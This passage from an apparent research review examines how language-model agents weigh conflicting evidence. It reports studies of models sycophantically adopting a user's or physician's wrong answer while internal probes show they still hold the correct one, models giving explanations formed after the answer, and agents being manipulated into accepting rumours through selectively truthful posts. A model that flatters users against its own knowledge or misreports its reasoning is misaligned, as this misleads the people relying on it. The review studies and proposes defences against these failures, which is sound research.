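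One of the paper's own examples also suggests that the model still had the relevant knowledge. Asked to reason step by step about a patient with untreated diabetes, Gemma-2-9B correctly worked out that the urine would show low bicarbonate, among other changes. It gave the same reasoning with and without the physician's hint. With the hint, however, it chose an option in which bicarbonate was high, so the change came when it went from its reasoning to an answer.

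A third study, *When Truth Is Overridden* (Wang, Li and colleagues, August 2025), used a logit lens, which shows what answer a model would give if the computation stopped at a certain layer. It reported that a wrong opinion from the user prevented Llama-3.1-8B from forming a strong preference for the correct answer. In Gemma-2-9B, Joswin and colleagues had instead seen the correct answer's probability follow its normal course until a late layer and then collapse. The order of the prompts may explain the difference, since the user's opinion came before the question in *When Truth Is Overridden*, while the hint came after it in Joswin and colleagues' study.

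| | Ni and Zou | Joswin and colleagues | Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Two-step facts, completed in words | Medical questions, answered with a letter | General exam questions, answered with a letter |
| Source of the wrong answer | Three peers, after the model has answered | One person's hint, after the question | The user's opinion, before the question |
| What the researchers read | An unstated premise | The correct letter | The preference between letters |
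| Reported result | The premise remains | The correct letter disappears in late layers | A preference for the correct letter never forms |

These results are compatible if a late layer mainly holds the letter the model is about to give, while the knowledge behind its original answer stays readable elsewhere. Ni and Zou have direct evidence that letters are a poor guide to a model's own answer. In an earlier experiment, they instructed a model to report a certain letter regardless of its own answer. The model's preference was known to differ from what it said, but their lens ranked the preferred letter first in 0 of 1,000 cases, so a model that was only following the instruction would seem to have lost its answer.

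The evidence that conflicting information erases the model's knowledge is therefore weak. The evidence that the knowledge is preserved covers only premises in facts that the model knew well, and it is weakest for Llama-3.1-8B, the one model that all three studies tested. Running the lens on the medical questions would give a more direct comparison. If the model's internal state still contained an unstated diagnosis after the physician's hint had changed the answer letter, the hint would have redirected the answer without erasing the knowledge.

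### How much claimed authority matters inside the model

The results of the same two multiple-choice studies differ more clearly on authority. Joswin and colleagues found that hints had more effect with each step up in the source's medical training. On questions the models had answered correctly on their own, Llama stayed correct only 15% of the time after a wrong hint from a physician, Qwen 29% and Gemma 34%. The same hint from a first-year student had almost no effect.

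Wang and colleagues tested seven models with about 7 billion parameters, including Llama-3.1-8B, and varied the expertise that the user claimed. The models agreed with the user's wrong opinion 63.7% of the time on average. Claiming to be an expert instead of a beginner changed a model's rate of agreement by at most 4.4 percentage points. The models' internal states also largely overlapped across levels of claimed expertise, and the researchers concluded that the models don't encode a user's authority.

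That conclusion is too general, since Llama-3.1-8B clearly distinguished a physician from a student in the other study. The credentials may have been less relevant in this one because its example of an advanced user is a professor of computer science, and the exam covers 57 subjects. A claim to be a physician is relevant to every medical question.

A more important difference is probably that the opinion came from the user, whose approval a model may seek whether the user is a beginner or a professor. When the hint reports someone else's view, that person's expertise matters more. Consistent with this, Wang and colleagues found that models agreed less often with "They believe" than with "I believe". In the arithmetic experiments, however, all nine models accepted a user's wrong value more often when the user said a calculator had shown it than when the user only claimed to believe it.

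Joswin and colleagues also looked for a general signal of authority. For each question, they subtracted the model's internal state without a hint from its state with the physician's hint, then added the difference to a new run without the hint. This reproduced 63% to 82% of the answer changes the hint had caused. Adding the average difference across questions changed at most 7%. They infer that the signal is tied to each question's content and that simple corrections won't work. But each difference also pushes the model toward a particular letter, and pushes toward A, B, C and D would tend to cancel in the average. Averaging separately for each hinted letter would be a fairer test.

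### Information that can be decoded but isn't used

A probe or lens shows only that information is present in the model's state. To show that the information affects the answer, researchers have to change it and see whether the answer changes. This limit also applies to the probes used to look for statistical validity in an analyst's claims.

In the arithmetic experiments, a model could reject some wrong values from the last digit alone. For example, 4 × 28 + 15 must end in 7, which rules out 138 but not 137. Kawada and Kellis found a direction in the internal states that separated values with the right last digit from values with the wrong one. The distinction was easier to decode in Llama-3.1-8B (a score of 0.84, with chance near 0.47) than in Gemma-4-E4B (0.75). When the researchers pushed Gemma's state along this direction, the share of shown values it accepted rose from 37% at the most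 negative setting to 53% at the most positive. The same push didn't change Llama's behaviour, which suggests that Llama wasn't using this information to decide which values to accept.

Ni and Zou did a similar test on models that had given in to their peers. Adding the direction for the original premise, such as Spain, restored the original answer in up to 41% of cases for Qwen3.5-4B, compared with 8% for an unrelated premise. For Qwen3.6-27B the figures were 19% and 9%, a less certain difference. Adding the original premise's direction had no effect in Llama or Gemma-4-E4B, even though the premise was about as readable in Gemma-4-E4B as in Qwen3.6-27B. These tests were exploratory, and a model might use the premise in a way that adding a direction at one position doesn't affect.

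Reading agents' answers from their internal states does not make a group more accurate than using the answers they state. Ni and Zou let copies of each model debate freely, then compared the stated answers with those ranked highest in the agents' internal states. After the first round of discussion, votes based on the stated answers were correct at least as often in all four models. For Qwen3.5-4B, the figures were 76% for stated answers and 71% for internal ones.

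A model's account of its own judgement can also fail to match the cause of its answer. On 60 arithmetic problems, Kawada and Kellis separated Llama-3.1-8B's internal state into the part that a Jacobian lens can translate into words and the remainder. They then replaced each part with its counterpart from a run in which the model had not adopted the reported value. Replacing the translatable part changed nothing, and the model still adopted 28 of the 60 values, but replacing the remainder reduced this to zero. However, the split depends on the tool, because another method of finding readable features captured 75% of the effect.

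The researchers also asked the model whether the reported value was correct. When they asked before it answered the problem, its reply was yes 58 times out of 60, whichever part they had replaced. When they asked afterwards, its reply was yes 29 times if they had changed nothing and never if they had replaced the remainder. These later replies followed the answer the model had just given, so asking a model why it sided with its peers, as Weng and colleagues did, may produce an explanation formed only after it answered.

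## Methods for giving evidence its proper weight

Prompt instructions have only partly corrected the faults described so far. A weighting rule made two Qwen models use track records. But a checklist of statistical flaws seems to have lowered trust in valid statistics as well as flawed ones, and notes about copying worked on only some judges. Most of the methods below instead change how a system combines reports, chooses which agents speak or checks a claim.

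### Learning reliability from verified outcomes

An agent that later learns which answers were right can keep a track record for each adviser. The simplest way to estimate an adviser's accuracy is Laplace's rule of succession, which starts the count at one right and one wrong answer. After two right answers, the estimate is 3/4. If the third answer is wrong, the estimate falls to 3/5, and the adviser's log-odds weight on a yes-or-no question drops from 1.10 to 0.41.

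That count is only an illustration, and *BaRe-Mem* (Feng, Huang and Poria, September 2026) uses a different rule. It scores a right answer as +1 and a wrong one as −1, and predicts each adviser's next score with a Bayesian regression. After each answer, it moves the prediction part of the way toward the actual score. In the simplest case, with one adviser, one kind of question and a prior variance of 1, the prediction moves half of the way after the first answer, a third after the second and a quarter after the third.

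| Verified outcomes | Simple count | BaRe-Mem's rule, simplest case |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 50% |
| Right | 67% | 66% |
| Right, right | 75% | 72% |
| Right, right, wrong | 60% | 59% |
| Wrong every time, over very many answers | Close to 0% | About 16% |

The regression takes as input the central model's internal representation of the question and the proposed answer, so an adviser's success on one question raises the estimate for that adviser most on similar questions. This is useful because advisers have different strengths. R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, for example, was the most accurate of the six advisers on BIG-Bench Hard and the least accurate on a test of everyday physics.

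BaRe-Mem uses the estimates to reduce the attention that the central model pays to the weaker advisers' text, and to decide whether to consult anyone at all. Let T be the estimated reliability of the best adviser and κ the model's chance of being right alone. Let ρ be its chance of being right when it has trustworthy advice, and δ the accuracy it loses to unreliable advice. The model consults if

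T(ρ − κ) ≥ (1 − T)δ.

If ρ is 90% and δ is 20 points, a model that is right 60% of the time on its own should consult if T is at least 40%. For a model that is right 80% of the time on its own, the threshold rises to 67%.

Feng and colleagues replaced a growing share of the advisers' answers with fluent but wrong ones. The table shows Qwen3-14B's accuracy on six of the harder question sets.

| Accuracy (%) by share of misleading answers | 0% | 50% | 100% |
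|---|---|---|---|
| No advice | 66.5 | 66.5 | 66.5 |
| Majority vote of the advisers | 64.1 | 24.5 | 1.2 |
| Debate | 69.2 | 62.6 | 55.4 |
| All advice, without the memory | 69.8 | 60.4 | 50.6 |
| Memory, always consulting | 75.6 | 69.5 | 54.7 |
| BaRe-Mem | 76.1 | 71.6 | 68.6 |

Weighting the advisers helps until nearly all of them are wrong, because then it no longer matters which one the central model trusts most. BaRe-Mem avoids most of the harm from wrong advice by cutting the share of questions on which it consults the advisers from 90% to 21%. All six central models showed the same pattern.

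Part of the gain with unaltered advice came from one adviser, R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, being better than Qwen3-14B at BIG-Bench Hard questions, which made up 37% of the total. R1-Distill-Qwen-7B solved 45.6% of them, while Qwen3-14B solved 33.1% alone. Giving all of these questions to R1-Distill-Qwen-7B would have produced 4.7 of the 9.6 points gained.

BaRe-Mem also has an advantage in the comparison with voting and debate, because only it learns from verified answers. A comparison with a plain count of past successes is fairer. When a lead agent had to assign parts of a task to workers and accept the first reply, the share of parts completed was 1.4 to 6.9 percentage points higher with BaRe-Mem than with success counts, depending on the lead model. Feedback on about 170 questions, fewer than 1% of the total, was enough to give clear gains.

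The method needs access to the model's internal states, so it can't run on a model available only through an API. It also gives old and new outcomes equal weight. An adviser that is right 90 times and then wrong ten times in a row would still have a reliability of 89% under the simple count, and BaRe-Mem would be similarly slow to adjust. The experiments varied the share of misleading answers only between runs, so they didn't test an adviser that earns trust and then starts to mislead.

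### Sources with predictable biases

A single reliability number is too crude for a source that consistently errs in one direction. A planner that always lists one more workout a week than its owner completes is never right, so its reliability is zero, but anyone who knows about the error can subtract one to get the true number.

In *Selective QA over Conflicting Multi-Source Personal Memory* (May 2026), Yang, Schonlau and Sucholutsky tested ways to weigh conflicting sources, using the records of 480 synthetic people. Each person had a profile, a planner, daily self-reports, an activity log and a device log, which disagreed about things like sleep, work and exercise. The best method used labelled examples to learn how often each source gives each possible answer, depending on which answer is true. It then used Bayes' rule to find the most likely answer.

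| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Majority vote of the sources | About 69% |
| Best language model, asked directly | 68.6% |
| Best language model, told how each source tends to err | 70.0% |
| Best single source for each question, chosen with labels | 77.3% |
| Learned error patterns of all the sources | 80.3% |

Most of the improvement over majority vote came from knowing which source to use for which question. Combining all five sources added another 3 points.

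The four language models tested included GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. Difficulty reading the records explains little of their lower accuracy, because GPT-5.4 scored only 71.4% even when it received the same extracted answers as the learned method. But GPT-5.4 had no labelled examples in that comparison, so the result is stronger evidence about the value of labels than about the model's reasoning. Telling a model that planners overstate exercise leaves out how much they overstate it. In one run, adding worked examples to the prompt raised GPT-5.4's accuracy by 6.5 points, but it still scored below the learned method.

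The learned method was also better than the language models at identifying questions it should not answer. When it could abstain, it answered 78.3% of the questions and got 85.3% of those right. These figures imply that it would have been right on only about 62% of the questions it skipped. Abstaining improved the language models' accuracy by less than 2 percentage points, and one of them, DeepSeek V3.2, never abstained.

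The same program generated the people in the training and test sets, so the sources had exactly the same biases in both. Real people differ in how much they exaggerate, and a new user has no labelled history.

### Agents that share errors

When nobody can verify answers, some methods give more weight to the agents that most often agree with the consensus. This backfires if many of the agents run on the same model.

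*Where Is the Truth When AI Agents Disagree?* (Berti-Equille, November 2026) tested 13 agents built on five base models with up to 14 billion parameters. Six agents used Llama 3.2 and were right on 43% to 49% of a sample of MMLU questions, while four used Qwen2.5 and were right on 76% to 83%. Dawid–Skene, a standard method for estimating reliability from agreement, ranked the Llama agents as the most reliable. It scored 50.0%, compared with 62.4% for a plain majority vote.

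Her alternative, dependence-aware belief propagation, works as follows:

1. Group the agents by base model, or by how often they give the same answer.
2. Divide each agent's vote by the size of its group, so that a group counts as about one vote, and estimate how likely each answer is.
3. Raise the estimated reliability of agents whose answers look likely, and lower that of the others.
4. Repeat the vote with the new reliabilities until the answers settle.

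The table gives results for the version that groups agents by base model. The last column gives results for the single agent that did best on a labelled half of the questions, tested on the other half.

| Accuracy (%) | Majority vote | Dependence-aware method | Best agent, chosen with labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 62.4 | 71.6 | 82.3 |
| SciQ (school science) | 96.9 | 97.6 | 97.6 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 65.0 | 58.6 | 80.1 |
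| ARC (school reasoning) | 84.7 | 87.9 | 90.5 |

Only the gain over majority vote on MMLU was statistically significant. It shrank to about 3 points on a larger set of 10,000 questions. Nearly all of it came from the first discounted vote, and the later repetitions mainly improved the ranking of the agents.

The gain also depends on whether the largest group is the most accurate. Berti-Equille repeated the test on hundreds of smaller pools drawn from the same agents. Among the randomly drawn pools on MMLU, the method beat majority vote in 98% of those where the largest group was not the most accurate, typically by 10 points. It lost in 84% of those where the largest group was the most accurate, typically by 3 points.

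This reversal doesn't mean that copies deserve extra votes. The discount removes the weight a group gets from its size but does little to replace it with weight for accuracy. On a question with four options, the benchmark gives a source that is right 80% of the time 2.6 times the weight of one that is right 46% of the time, while one vote per group gives them equal weight. Majority vote gives the more accurate group more weight only if that group has more members, as it did in the pools where the discount did harm.

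A user would therefore need to know whether the largest group is also the best, and neither of the two label-free statistics that Berti-Equille tried could be used to determine this. A more direct solution is to label a few questions and pick the agent that gets the most right. With 20 labelled questions, this gave 80.5% accuracy on MMLU, against 71.1% for the dependence-aware method, and it beat every combination method tested on ARC and TruthfulQA. Giving the known answers to the dependence-aware method instead barely changed its results.

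Picking one agent works well here because the agents were so unequal. Among equally accurate agents with unrelated errors, a vote would do better.

### Getting agents to share what they know

No voting rule can recover a fact that an agent never mentions. Consilience, a method from Babu, Kaur and colleagues (August 2026), manages the discussion so that agents share their private facts before they decide.

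After each message, every agent gives a probability for each answer. The system then calculates six numbers: how uncertain the group is, how much its members disagree, how repetitive the last message was, how much new evidence it added, how long the discussion has become, and whether the group has become confident too early. The system flags premature consensus when the leading answer has an average probability above 70% early in the discussion and the last message added little evidence.

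In the simplest version, fixed rules turn these numbers into the next step:

- If the group is confident without much new evidence, ask an agent to challenge the leading answer.
- If the agents disagree strongly, ask one to explain why.
- If the discussion is repetitive or uninformative, ask for a relevant fact that nobody has shared.
- Otherwise, ask an agent that has said little to contribute.

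The first two requests go to the agent whose view differs most from the group's, and the other two go to the agent that has spoken least. The agents stop and vote once they have talked for a minimum number of rounds, one answer is clearly ahead, disagreement is low and the system detects no premature consensus. They also stop when they reach a maximum number of rounds.

On HiddenBench, the benchmark of tasks in which the facts are divided among agents, this version averaged 83% across 12 models, including Qwen3, Llama 3.1 and DeepSeek-v4. Ordinary discussion in turns averaged 26%, and agents that had all the facts from the start but didn't discuss them averaged 70%.

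Consilience's 13-point advantage over having all the facts is doubtful because its scores and the comparison scores apparently come from different cases. Consilience's scores are all multiples of 1/45, while the comparison scores fit 65 tasks run three times each. This difference could explain much of the 13-point advantage, but it is unlikely to explain the 57-point advantage over ordinary discussion.

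Much of the larger gain may come simply from asking for private facts. Removing the request addressed to quiet agents hurt accuracy most, and removing the request for unshared facts also hurt it substantially, but removing the request to explain disagreements made little difference. Choosing at random among the steps the system classed as acceptable worked about as well as following its preferred choice. Babu and colleagues don't report the obvious comparison between Consilience and a single instruction to disclose everything, even though full disclosure at the start had already brought GPT-4.1 to 92.6% on some of these tasks.

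The evidence on when to stop a discussion is weaker still. In another version, a language model chooses each step and can end the discussion by calling the vote. This option made no difference to accuracy on average. It lowered the smallest model's accuracy from 33.3% to 22.2% and raised that of DeepSeek-v4-Pro from 95.6% to 100%. These results don't show the pattern Babu and colleagues describe, in which the option helps smaller models by ending discussions before they drift, while larger models benefit from talking longer.

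Consilience also comes with a narrow statistical guarantee. Before choosing a step, the system tries every available one and compares the results on a score built from the six numbers. The guarantee is that, with a chosen probability such as 90%, the proposed step's score will fall below the best step's by no more than a threshold learned from earlier discussions. A discussion can meet this standard at every step and still end in the wrong answer. Trying every step also takes a lot of computation. With four agents and four possible steps, the system generates four messages and 16 sets of beliefs to add one message to the discussion.

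### Peers that agree with a mistaken user

If an agent tends to agree with the user, its support for the user's claim is weak evidence. In April 2026, Kasprova, Parulekar and colleagues tested whether agents do better when they know which of their peers have this tendency (*Too Polite to Disagree*). The study used six Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models with 3 to 32 billion parameters.

The researchers first asked each model a multiple-choice question alone, then told it that the user favoured a wrong answer and asked whether the user was right. One of their three sycophancy scores is the share of questions on which the model answers that the user is right after giving a different answer alone. They turned the scores into labels ranging from least to very sycophantic. The six models then discussed new questions over several rounds, and each saw its peers' labels next to their answers.

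The labels raised the accuracy of the final majority by 10.5 percentage points. Llama 3B gained the most, at 22 points. Kasprova and colleagues also report a 14% gain from using the same scores on 15 new subjects. Randomly assigned labels did worse, so the effect wasn't only due to the word "sycophantic" appearing in the prompt.

However, the user was wrong on every question, so disagreeing with the user was always correct. Ranking the agents by sycophancy was therefore close to ranking them by accuracy on the task, and anything that made them more contrary would have raised their scores. The study can't show whether the labels would also lead agents to reject users who are right. Kasprova and colleagues consider it an advantage that the scores need no answer key, but they needed one to make sure the user's answers were wrong.

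The labels also don't show that a sycophantic peer's disagreement can be stronger evidence than its agreement. Suppose such a peer accepts 95% of users' right claims and 60% of their wrong ones. Its agreement raises the odds that the user is right by a factor of only 1.6, while its disagreement raises the odds that the user is wrong by a factor of 8. An agent should therefore discount the peer's agreement but take its objections seriously, whereas a label that marks the peer as less credible may lead other agents to discount both.

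### Voting compared with a judge

A judge that rereads the evidence could in principle catch an error that all the voters share. In November 2026, Hu, He and colleagues compared this kind of judge with voting in *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel*, using 14 models from the GPT, Claude, Qwen and DeepSeek families. The agents read true posts about real news events and decided whether the posts supported a rumour, which the posts suggested but did not establish.

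Individual agents accepted the rumour in more than 70% of cases on average. A majority vote among five copies of the same model accepted it in 59.6% to 75.0% of cases, depending on the group of models. A judge given the posts and the five agents' reports accepted it in 57.7% to 69.5%.

Voting couldn't help because the agents' errors were common and correlated. If each of five agents had an independent 72% chance of accepting a rumour, the majority would accept it 86% of the time. The majority's actual acceptance rates stayed close to those of individual agents, which suggests that the five copies mostly accepted or rejected the same rumours.

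The judge did at most slightly better. It saw the evidence and five explanations of what that evidence meant, which were often confident and mostly in agreement. The experiment doesn't show how much those explanations swayed the judge. A judge without them would be in much the same position as the individual agents, which also accepted most of the rumours.

A more specific check by Hu and colleagues worked better. They used GPT-4.1-mini to classify each post by whether it would establish the claim by itself or only make it more plausible. They then warned the agent if the posts promoted a claim that none of them established. This raised the accuracy of four models' decisions by 5.6 to 29.0 percentage points.

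The check is strict and misses claims that follow only from several posts taken together. It found direct support for 6.3% of the rumours and only 38.8% of the other claims. The sample contained 158 rumours and 80 other claims, so an agent that accepted only directly supported claims would have been right 75% of the time, compared with 66% for one that rejected everything. If two thirds of the claims had been sound instead, the same policy would have been right 57% of the time, compared with 67% for accepting everything. The check is therefore most useful where unsupported claims are common or harmful, and where someone can investigate the claims it flags.
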